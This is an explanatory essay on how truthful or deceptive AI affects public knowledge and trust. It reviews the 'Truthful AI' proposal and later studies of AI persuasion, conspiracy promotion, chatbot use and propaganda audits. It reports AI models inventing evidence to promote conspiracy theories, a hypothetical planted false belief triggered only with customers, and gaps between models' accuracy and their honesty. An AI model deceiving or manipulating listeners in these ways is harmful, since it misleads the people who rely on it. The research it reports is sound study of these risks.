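# How truthful or deceptive AI affects what a society knows and whom it trusts

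## The argument of "Truthful AI"

People take most of what they believe from others, such as teachers, doctors, newspapers and friends. How much a society knows therefore depends on its collective epistemics, meaning how well it forms, checks, shares and corrects its beliefs, and on whether listeners can tell which speakers deserve belief. Chatbots and other conversational AI systems are a new kind of speaker. They answer questions about medicine, law, politics and science for very large numbers of people, and they can state a falsehood as fluently as a truth.

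Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, argued that a great deal hangs on how often such systems say false things, and that society should hold them to a higher standard than it holds people. Seven of the eight authors worked at Oxford and one at the AI company OpenAI. They wrote in the days of the language model GPT-3, when few people relied on AI text for anything important, and they granted that AI lying did not yet look like a major concern. Their argument was about what would follow once people did rely on it. (The Berkeley research group Truthful AI, which Evans now directs, shares the paper's name.)

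"Truthful AI" proposes truthfulness standards, which are sets of criteria, usually with a minimum level, for how truthful an AI system must be. An institution would certify systems before release, rule on disputed statements afterwards, or both. The paper also warns that political interests might capture such an institution.

### The terms

A truthful AI system, in this vocabulary, rarely states falsehoods, whatever it may "believe". An honest AI system asserts only what it believes, which may still be false. Each definition compares a statement with something different:

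- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;
- honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

Evans and colleagues also define an "undeluded" system as one whose beliefs are all true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can spread errors without breaking an honesty rule. A system that states nothing is trivially truthful and honest, so developers also have to aim for usefulness.

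An AI lie is a false statement strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no selection for truth. Unlike a lie in the ordinary sense, it requires no intention. For example, suppose a company trains a system to write advertisements by reinforcing the variants that lead to sales. If certain false claims sell well, the system learns to make similar claims. The company may never have considered this possibility, and the system may have little understanding of what makes a statement true.

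The standard itself would forbid negligent falsehoods, a category that is broader and easier to prove. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, when an AI system of its day could feasibly have recognised this. Adjudicators would consider what information the system had, what contemporary AI could understand about the subject, and how much certainty the field requires, but not why the system made the statement. A claim that is more likely true than false can still fail if the system stated it far too confidently, while a properly hedged opinion on a contested question passes. Because the test depends on what AI can do at the time, it becomes stricter as the technology improves.

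All this covers only explicit claims, so it leaves out paltering, which is misleading people with statements that are each true. *Truthful AI* says that AI should ideally be clear and cooperative and avoid misleading anyone, but it describes those ideals as too vague to enforce and so starts with explicit claims. A later proposal from Forethought, a research organisation for which Cotton-Barratt now writes, goes further. *AI tools for collective epistemics* includes a "pedantic mode" in which no individual statement is even ambiguously misleading.

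### Why truthfulness rather than honesty

We usually ask people to be honest, so we forgive their mistakes but blame them for lying. Evans and colleagues thought this a poor model for rules about AI, partly because enforcing an honesty rule requires finding out what a system believes. A developer could evade the rule by building a system too opaque to read. Large systems made of many interacting parts pose a related problem. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false, and an AI system with a similar structure could mislead the public even though no identifiable part of it had contradicted its own beliefs.

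Five years after "Truthful AI", *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for catching knowing falsehoods, still describes it as difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that techniques for examining a model's internal workings can suggest what it "believes" in some cases.

Another objection to an honesty rule is that it can reward an AI system for holding false beliefs. Suppose a seller's AI system earns more by telling customers that a faulty car is sound. Under a strict honesty rule, it can comply either by reporting the fault or by coming to believe that the car is sound. Training that rewards both sales and honesty may push the system towards the false belief without anyone planning it. A cynical developer might also plant the belief, and perhaps activate it only when the system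 is talking to a customer. The false belief would not help the system comply with a truthfulness rule, which requires what it says to match the car's actual condition.

Tests have found that AI systems' statements can differ from their beliefs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests with adversarial prompts in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.46% for factual accuracy but only 68.99% for honesty. Among open models, larger ones tended to be more accurate but were not consistently more honest.

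Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalised part of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an answer as truthful if it gives the actual value of whatever the question asks about, and as honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. The two coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, but rewarding true answers still need not produce honesty. They prove that no training method can guarantee an honest system if it judges systems by their behaviour alone and has no preference among equally capable ones, even if every judgement during training is correct.

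A system that reports what it believes can behave identically in training to one that reports whatever the evaluator would judge to be true. Their answers differ only where the evaluator would be wrong. For example, if a human engineer labels computer code correctly throughout training, the difference would appear only when the deployed system meets a bug too subtle for any such engineer to notice.

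This supports the doubts of Evans and colleagues about certifying honesty, but it also raises a problem for their own proposal. A system of the second kind states falsehoods exactly where its evaluators err, and a truthfulness standard also relies on evaluators. Under that standard, nobody has to determine what an AI system believes, but the evaluators still have to be right about the world.

### Deceived or distrustful

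The core argument is short enough to lay out premise by premise.

1. AI systems will state some falsehoods among their truths, on matters where people act on what they hear.
2. Someone who hears a false statement either gives it more credence or does not.
3. If she does, her beliefs become less accurate and her actions suffer. The paper's example is a medical insurer's AI that wrongly tells a patient that her policy excludes an effective treatment, so that she goes without it.
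4. If she does not, and she cannot tell the system's false statements from its true ones, then her disbelief falls on the truths as well.
5. So falsehoods typically do harm whichever way the listener responds, and a widely followed standard that reduces their number does good.

The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, because people who could pick out the false statements would discard them. Evans and colleagues concede that AI systems might be bad liars for a while, but doubt that this will last as the systems grow more sophisticated. They take more seriously the possibility that people will check statements, since verifying a truth is often easier than discovering it. But checking takes time and effort, particularly when the data are hard to get, the reasoning is difficult, or there are many statements to check.

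Believing AI falsehoods and distrusting AI cause different harms. A patient who acts on a falsehood ends up worse off than if she had never asked, whereas someone who ignores AI altogether is no worse off than before AI existed and loses only what she could have gained. But ignoring AI does not protect her from its falsehoods, because other people spread them. A credulous person repeats an AI claim, a Wikipedia editor cites that person, and an author relies on the Wikipedia article. A reader determined to avoid AI falsehoods would have to become sceptical of nearly everything, which would damage trust between people.

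Soon after "Truthful AI" was published, a questioner suggested, roughly, that the problem might solve itself because people would learn that AI talks nonsense and only fools would believe it. Cotton-Barratt and Evans (2021), in *AMA on Truthful AI*, thought this overconfident. A system that is blatantly wrong all the time is not much use, so developers have reason to make systems fairly reliable on uncontroversial matters, which leads people to believe them. Readers may also fall for a witty or expert-sounding style, or not know that an AI wrote the text. Human charlatans keep devoted followers despite constantly saying false things, and an AI charlatan could run far more experiments on what works. How readily people actually believe AI falsehoods is an experimental question, which nobody could settle by reasoning alone in 2021.

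### Why AI raises the stakes

Before conversational AI, a speaker had to choose between reaching many people and adapting to each of them. A writer could reach a million readers with the same article, and a salesman could fit his pitch to one customer at a time. AI removes this trade-off. A small group can use it to start millions of personal conversations at once, each built from the claims most likely to convince that listener.

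Tailoring answers to each user also makes lies harder to catch. When a newspaper prints an error, one well-informed reader can spot it and write in, and everyone else benefits. A conversational system can tell that reader the truth and lie only to the people who know least about the subject, so those who could expose the lie never hear it.

The usual restraints on lying are also weaker for AI. Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, which is hard to show when no person chose the words. Social disapproval does not deter software, and its owner can claim that the falsehood was an accident. Until now, anyone who wanted to spread a lie on a large scale has also needed other people to tell it, any of whom might go to the press. With AI, that person needs only a platform and some computing power.

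But conversation also helps the listener, because she can ask questions. Evans and colleagues build on this with "truthfulness amplification", which means asking a truthful AI system about its own earlier statement to find out whether that statement was misleading or not fully true. A user might ask, "Would I change my mind about this if I researched it for a day?" Or she might ask whether an independent auditing firm would judge that the system had misled her in the last three minutes. If the auditors have a public record of past rulings, one answer to that question is clearly true and the other is negligently false. A system that had misled her using only literally true statements must then either admit it or tell an outright falsehood, which the standard forbids. Amplification can also catch honest mistakes. Someone who needs medical information can ask about the same point in several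 ways and check whether the answers agree, which works if the system's errors are at least partly independent.

The method needs systems that will answer such questions and never lie to cover an earlier failing. It also needs users who distrust any system that refuses to answer. The 2025 tests with adversarial prompts are somewhat encouraging, because many models that had answered dishonestly admitted it when the testers asked. However, those models had nothing in particular to gain by hiding it. Another problem is that a system that knows a user well enough to avoid misleading her could also guess whether she is likely to ask.

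### A worked example

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose an AI system makes 100 statements, 80 of which are true. A listener who cannot tell which are true gains 1 point by acting on a true statement and loses L points by acting on a false one.

If she trusts everything, she ends with 80 − 20L, where L is her loss from each falsehood. If she ignores everything, she ends with 0, so trusting is better only when L is below 4. When L is 6, trusting leaves her with −40, so she does better to ignore the system, even though she forgoes all 80 truths. If 95 of the statements are true instead of 80, trusting leaves her with 95 − 5L, which is better than ignoring the system as long as L is below 19. With a quarter as many falsehoods, the system is worth trusting on matters where an error does much more harm.

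She could also check every statement. Suppose each check reduces her total by c and always exposes a falsehood. She then acts only on the truths and ends with 80 − 100c. This is better than trusting the system when c is less than L/5, and better than ignoring it when c is less than 0.8. If 95 of the 100 statements are true, checking is better than trusting only when c is less than L/20. The table uses c = 0.5.

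| True statements out of 100 | Loss per falsehood (L) | Trust everything | Check everything | Ignore everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 80 | 6 | −40 | 30 | 0 |
| 95 | 3 | 80 | 45 | 0 |
| 95 | 20 | −5 | 45 | 0 |

With L at 3, the better system raises the listener's best result from 30 (by checking) to 80 (by trusting). Only 15 of the 50 extra points come from having more truths to act on. The other 35 come from no longer having to check, the benefit "Truthful AI" stresses most when it compares standards with "trust but verify".

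The last row shows how a more accurate system can leave people worse off by changing what they use it for. Suppose people respond to a more truthful system by bringing it more serious questions, so that L rises from 3 to 20. Trusting the 95% system now yields −5, compared with 20 for trusting the 80% system on small matters. Evans and colleagues call this the problem of rare harms and list it among the drawbacks of their proposal. Deliberate lies would make the problem worse. Evans and colleagues mention a person who is scrupulously accurate in order to win trust for a single high-stakes lie. That lie would barely change the person's average rate of truthfulness.

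They reply first that regular small harms may add up to more than rare large ones, so total harm could still fall. Second, a standard does not stop anyone from taking extra precautions where the stakes are high. In the last row, checking raises the figure from −5 to 45. When the questioner in 2021 raised the downsides of increased trust, Cotton-Barratt and Evans said they were sceptical of leaving a problem unfixed for fear of complacency, and put the burden of proof on anyone who would leave it unfixed.

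The first reply could prove right or wrong, as the table shows. The second is sound, but it depends on people noticing that they are in the table's last row. Someone who finds a system right nineteen times out of twenty becomes less inclined to check its answers, and the wrong one may look no different from the rest.

### What truthful AI might be good for

"Truthful AI" argues that truthful AI systems could bring large benefits. AI increasingly helps to produce knowledge and pass it on through schools and the media, so truthful systems could leave the public better informed. They could also help strangers cooperate. For example, the owner of a sound used car often cannot prove that it is sound, and a buyer who fears a bad one will not pay what it is worth. A truthful AI system that had inspected the car could tell the buyer it was sound, and a sale that both of them want would go through.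 Voters with accurate beliefs about candidates and policies could choose better and have better grounds for trusting institutions and one another. In science, a careful researcher could build on an AI system's literature review without redoing it. Truthful systems might even witness data collection, so that journals could ask for their testimony before publishing.

These benefits require different amounts of truthful AI. For science, it only has to be available. If a few universities and laboratories have reliable systems, their work improves whatever the rest of the world is using. "Truthful AI" puts the reduction of fraud and of accidental harm from AI in the same class. Better democratic decisions require truthful AI to be pervasive, because citizens pick up what they know from newspapers, school, friends and celebrities, and one reliable source among many unreliable ones changes little.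 The same reasoning seems to apply to public knowledge generally. Widespread cooperation also requires truthful AI to be pervasive, and perhaps requires that the buyer believe the system and the seller expect her to, since otherwise he has no reason to use it.

The benefits that matter most for a whole society require the most demanding truthfulness standards and are the most likely to draw AI into political controversy. All of these benefits are forecasts based on plausible mechanisms, and the paper offers no measurements of them. In later work, *AI for epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar (2026) argue that feedback loops could push a society towards either much better or much worse epistemics than any in history.

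### What it would cost, and whether the market would provide it

Some falsehoods are useful. Where the audience can know that a statement is false, as with fiction or a simplified lesson for children, a caveat at the start is enough. White lies and lies that protect secrets are harder cases, because they work only if people believe them. Evans and colleagues answer that a system can decline to comment, as long as it does so consistently enough that the refusal reveals nothing. For the remaining cases, they would allow supervised exceptions, such as undercover police work under a court order, and systems would be truthful about when they might state falsehoods.

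Standards also cost money, both to meet and to enforce. "Truthful AI" argues that they should be compared with other ways of avoiding AI falsehoods. Having users check every important statement takes more work as the number of statements grows, whereas much of the cost of a standard comes at the beginning. Regulators can also set lenient standards while the technology is weak and tighten them later. In fields where falsehoods do exceptional damage, standards are meant to keep inadequate systems off the market.

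"Truthful AI" argues that the market alone would probably supply too little truthful AI. Companies may compete to supply it if customers prefer it, but the paper argues that customers probably won't care enough unless society already expects truthfulness and treats it as a reason to choose one product over another. Even then, the market would probably fall short for three reasons. Any developer can use research on truthful systems, so no single developer has reason to pay for enough of it. Part of the benefit of a truthful system goes to people who never bought it, because it increases trust generally. And customers cannot pay to avoid falsehoods that they fail to detect. The paper compares this to corruption, which persists in many countries and varies enormously between them, even though customers would presumably rather deal with honest firms.

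The record since 2021 gives some support to the view that market competition will make AI more truthful. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, frontier models now make up false information less often than they did, and this did not require a general truthfulness standard of the kind "Truthful AI" proposed. But competition should reduce mistakes that users notice and complain about, so this improvement does not show that it would also reduce falsehoods selected because the listener will not notice them, which generate no complaints.

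Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, who both co-wrote "Truthful AI" in 2021, returned to the question in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026). They expect that as AI takes over more of its own development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong tools for finding out what is true. They think the hard part will eventually be getting people to trust the right tools.

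## Experiments in which AI tries to change beliefs

Evans and colleagues' 2021 argument assumes that people cannot tell an AI system's false statements from its true ones. The argument would be much weaker if there were a truth advantage, meaning that true claims tend to persuade or spread better than false ones. Even people who never check claims would then have some protection, because most falsehoods would fail to convince them. Several teams have tested for a truth advantage by having AI systems argue for true and false conclusions and measuring how much people's beliefs change.

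### Conspiracy theories, for and against

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 3,996 American adults. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue that the theory was true ("bunking") or false ("debunking"). After the conversation, which typically took five to ten minutes, participants rated their belief again. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so debunking nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

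In Study 1, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o retrained to refuse almost nothing, and they allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points on average and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. Debunking produced large changes more often, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for bunking. Bunking convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon theirs.

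People also thought better of the AI when it misled them. On a seven-point scale, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking, and participants rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger and more informative. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because participants had chosen theories they half believed, which a debunking AI had to contradict. The gap in trust is small, but it is evidence against the hope that people will learn to distrust a deceptive system by talking to it.

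The new beliefs were easy to undo. The researchers told everyone in the bunking group that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI then rebutted the first AI's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately, from a system that could read the whole deceptive conversation. People misled by an AI outside an experiment rarely get such a correction.

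Study 2 repeated the experiment using the ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards in place. The model tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9, much the same as in the first experiment.

### An instruction to be accurate

Study 3 comes closest to testing the kind of truthfulness standard Evans and colleagues proposed. The researchers again used the ordinary GPT-4o, but they no longer allowed it to invent evidence and told it to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of debunking stayed about the same, at 11.0 points, but the effect of bunking fell to 4.6 points. Only 5.9% of the bunking AI's claims were clearly false, down from 22.8% in Study 2.

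Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model did not follow the researchers' instructions. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, it did not try to promote the theory, and it often ended up arguing against the theory while laying out the facts. Belief in the theory dropped by 14.4 points in those conversations. But accuracy also made the model less persuasive when it did promote the theory, with an effect only 64% as large as in Study 2.

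Much of what remained seems to be paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A model that is not allowed to invent a document can still pick out suggestive facts, leave out the context, and combine true statements so that the reader draws a false conclusion. For example, it could suggest that the government controls people with chemicals sprayed from aircraft by describing real secret experiments and real cloud seeding without mentioning that the trails behind aircraft are condensation. Even in the first two studies, most of the bunking AI's claims were accurate. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, and where a fact-checker would find little to flag, it still raised belief by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2.

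On these figures, a rule that covers only explicit claims, like the one Evans and colleagues proposed, removes about three fifths of the harm. The rest needs other remedies, such as questioning the AI about what it has just said. The estimate comes from one model, in a study that the researchers did not preregister separately. The rule was also only a line in the model's instructions, so anyone who writes those instructions can delete it.

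Safeguards that developers build into the model are harder to remove. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues tested four of the most advanced models available at the time. They kept the developers' default safety settings but again gave the models permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
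| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory. Developers can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but three leading developers had not done so. With their models, debunking lowered belief by between 17.1 and 25.3 points, and neither promoting nor debunking had a consistent advantage. Of these three models, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, so lying more may not make an AI more convincing.

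### What people pass on

Truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to share. Participants in Study 4 wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would publicly support the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would oppose it publicly rose by 22. After bunking by Claude or Grok, public support rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Gemini produced no detectable change. When the analysis included only conversations where the model argued its assigned side, debunking shifted what people would post about three times as much as bunking did.

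The gap was just as large among people whose own belief had not moved towards the AI's side, so it was not because debunking had changed more minds. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about sharing claims that could be false, since being caught sharing something false damages their reputation.

If people hesitate to repeat what an AI has persuaded them to believe, fewer AI falsehoods will reach cautious people second-hand than Evans and colleagues supposed. It is hard to say how many fewer, because the posts were hypothetical and people may tell a friend things they would not post under their own name.

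### What makes an AI persuasive

Nearly all the good evidence about conspiracy theories is on one side, which is not true of most political questions. The largest experiments so far were about political questions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about issues drawn from a list of 707. The AI argued for a position the researchers had chosen. The researchers then measured participants' agreement with that position on a 100-point scale and compared it with a control group's.

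The best predictor of persuasion was information density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions. The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some methods that psychologists favour, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

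The table compares this with the other ways of making an AI more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

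The two largest gains come from post-training, the work a developer does to shape a model's behaviour after its initial training on text. The versions of GPT-4o were seven months apart and differed only in their post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which draft reply would change the listener's mind most, and used it to choose replies. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive AI therefore doesn't need the biggest model or permission from a company that has safeguards.

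Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given the strong concern about it in "Truthful AI". In the experiments the AI knew the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender, party and other details. None of this added as much as one point, and the average gain was about a twentieth of the effect without personalisation. An AI's ability to hold many conversations at once is still a reason for concern, but tailoring them to each listener so far seems to add little to it. Personalisation could matter more when a system has talked with someone for months and knows far more about them than a survey can reveal. It could also matter more if an AI used personal information to lie only to people unable to spot it, which these experiments did not test.

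### Persuasion and accuracy

In fact-checking, 81% of the claims in the political conversations were rated accurate. But whatever made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. When the newer model's instructions called for facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages across the conditions they tested were 9.4 points and 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate.

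The evidence suggests that the falsehoods are a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people are persuaded. Instructing one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The fabrication test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but its result agrees with the analysis across conditions.

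The conspiracy experiments seem to conflict with this, since banning falsehoods removed most of the AI's effect when it argued for conspiracy theories. I think the subject matter explains the difference. An advocate on either side of a housing policy debate has plenty of true things to say and so gains little by lying, but there are far fewer true things to say in favour of a faked moon landing. If that is right, a truthfulness standard would do the most good where the facts are most one-sided, and would barely restrain an AI that argues for one side of an ordinary political dispute.

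Two later studies support the view that people respond to the amount of information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When they limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it no longer had a lead over the debaters, who had been coached by then.

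In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to find out why debunking works. They removed possible causes one at a time, and only one mattered much. Debunking normally lowered belief by 10.9 points, but by only 3.8 when the AI could not use facts and reasoned argument. Corrections and deceptions both seem to work by supplying many relevant claims that the listener has not heard before.

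AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI debunking within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. It lowered belief by about 7 points. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied more on urging people not to jump to conclusions.

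### Whether listeners can tell

If people respond to the number of claims, they need to notice which ones are false, and they appear unable to. In the comparison with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is the most direct support yet for the premise of the 2021 argument.

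In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are easier to persuade of right answers than wrong ones, using reasoning questions with definite answers. Their first experiment found no advantage for the truth. In their fourth, where participants had been very sure of their answers, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one. AI persuaders succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Truth may therefore have some advantage when people already hold a firm view, though possibly a smaller one when an AI is arguing.

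In the same experiments, feedback made people more discerning. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, at least as often as an AI that had always been right. People who consult a chatbot about their health or savings may wait years for feedback or never get it.

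A good track record can also be dangerous. In the first experiment, some participants used an AI that gave four right answers in a row and then argued for a wrong answer to a question they felt unsure about. It persuaded 23 of 24. Evans and colleagues saw this danger in a liar who is otherwise accurate.

### Warnings and distrust

A warning might put people on their guard even if they cannot pick out the false claims, but its effect depends heavily on what it says. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested 1,500 British adults and found that labelling a persuasive chatbot as AI made no difference, presumably because nearly everyone already knew. Telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and what its instructions were, cut its effect from about 13 points to 6.3. Participants who saw this disclosure also thought worse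 of the campaign behind the chatbot, which could be a problem for an honest public health campaign.

Orchinik and Rand (2026) got a similar result in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* with a short general warning that AI can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut political persuasion by 48% without significantly reducing trust in AI.

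According to the 2021 argument, suspicion will be harmful because people will also doubt what is true. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a similar idea by having ChatGPT truthfully correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party made the corrections 28% less effective, and the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. These participants wrote and argued back more, so their distrust did not come from losing interest.

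Distrust weakens accurate corrections, as Evans and colleagues expected, but is far from cancelling them. In a pooled analysis in *Just the Facts*, debunking worked better on people who trusted AI more, but it still lowered belief by 10.7 points among those with low trust. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds also made no detectable difference to debunking. That estimate is imprecise, but the warning is unlikely to have cut the effect by half. Perhaps strong evidence can persuade suspicious people when one-sided political advocacy cannot. None of these studies gave the same warning before both true and false arguments, so they can't show whether warnings make people more discerning or just harder to persuade.

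### How far the results carry over

None of the participants in these experiments had sought out the conversation. They were mostly paid volunteers from online panels, along with some psychology students, and they usually had to exchange at least two messages before they could move on. In the political experiments they averaged seven exchanges, well above the minimum, but people who come across a campaign's chatbot on their own time can close the window. Long conversations full of claims persuade best, but people may also be least willing to finish them.

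The effects also fade. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained. In the comparison with human experts, which has the longest follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Evidence that debunking soon after the shootings still had a benefit one to two months later was mixed. A single conversation with a deceptive AI therefore probably does little permanent damage to most people's political opinions. The larger risk would come from systems that people consult every day, which an experiment with one assigned conversation cannot measure.

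## What people learn from chatbots in ordinary use

Most people who talk to a chatbot have a question of their own, and nobody has told the system which side to argue. The effect on public knowledge depends on how many people ask, how good the answers are, and where they would otherwise have looked.

### How many people ask

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 adults in the four days after Britain's 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32% had used one to look up political information relevant to their vote, which comes to 13% of eligible voters. Of those who did, 87% thought the answers were accurate. Chatbots were still a minor source. When asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, 9% of respondents named chatbots and 54%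 named television.

A small but growing share of Americans get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. Only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults surveyed in mid-October were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections.

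The Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a much higher figure from a National Conference on Citizenship poll, in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since "AI" can also include the summaries that search engines now place above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes, so many more people read AI answers than seek them out.

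Many people who use chatbots have little confidence in what they read there. The polling centre AP-NORC (2026) found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% of US adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, but 49% had little or no confidence that information from chatbots or AI search was reliable. (Pew Research Center (2026) puts daily use higher, at about a quarter.) Among people who ever get news from chatbots, 57% told Haner's colleagues that they see inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure covers only the errors people noticed, or thought they noticed. Many people seem to distrust AI in general and use it anyway, although Evans and colleagues treated believing AI and distrusting it as alternatives.

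### Chatbots compared with search engines

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also ran randomised trials with 2,858 people to test how such use affects beliefs. In the first trial, 1,147 UK residents rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine. Afterwards they rated all the statements again. Changes in their ratings on the other two topics showed how much their ratings would have changed without the research.

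Researching a topic made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by nearly the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. In the units of the researchers' statistical model, people agreed with true statements more than false ones by 0.67 overall, and researching a topic widened that gap by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this gain by only 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users could therefore have learned up to a third less than search engine users, or up to half more. They finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users. Trust in institutions, experts and the media changed by similar amounts in both groups.

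The second trial, with 1,711 people, tested whether instructions to the chatbot could spoil this result. Some participants used the ordinary GPT-4o, while others used a version told to argue for a randomly chosen view of the issue or a sycophantic version told to support whatever the user already believed. Neither set of instructions had a detectable effect on what people came to believe.

This result is surprising because GPT-4o moved people's opinions considerably in the experiments on deliberate persuasion. Averaging across participants may explain some of the difference. If a chatbot argues for a random side, it will push some people towards the truth and others away from it, and the two effects can cancel out. A sycophantic chatbot could likewise strengthen both correct and mistaken beliefs. The trial is good evidence that these instructions did not make the group as a whole worse informed,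 but weaker evidence that they had no effect on individuals. The task also differed from the persuasion experiments, because participants were researching a topic and could pursue their own questions.

The models in these trials are now old, and the researchers note that they did not test the newest chatbots, which can usually search the web. The comparison may also have involved some AI, since search engines had begun to show AI summaries. The UK AI Security Institute's plain-language account, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That seems fair for much-discussed national issues and short sessions.

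### False stories from foreign governments

Auditors ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions and score its answers, but they do not measure what readers believe.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an audit that the American broadcaster carried out with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or actors aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with internet access, and compared the answers with results from four search engines and with the AI summaries that three of those engines displayed.

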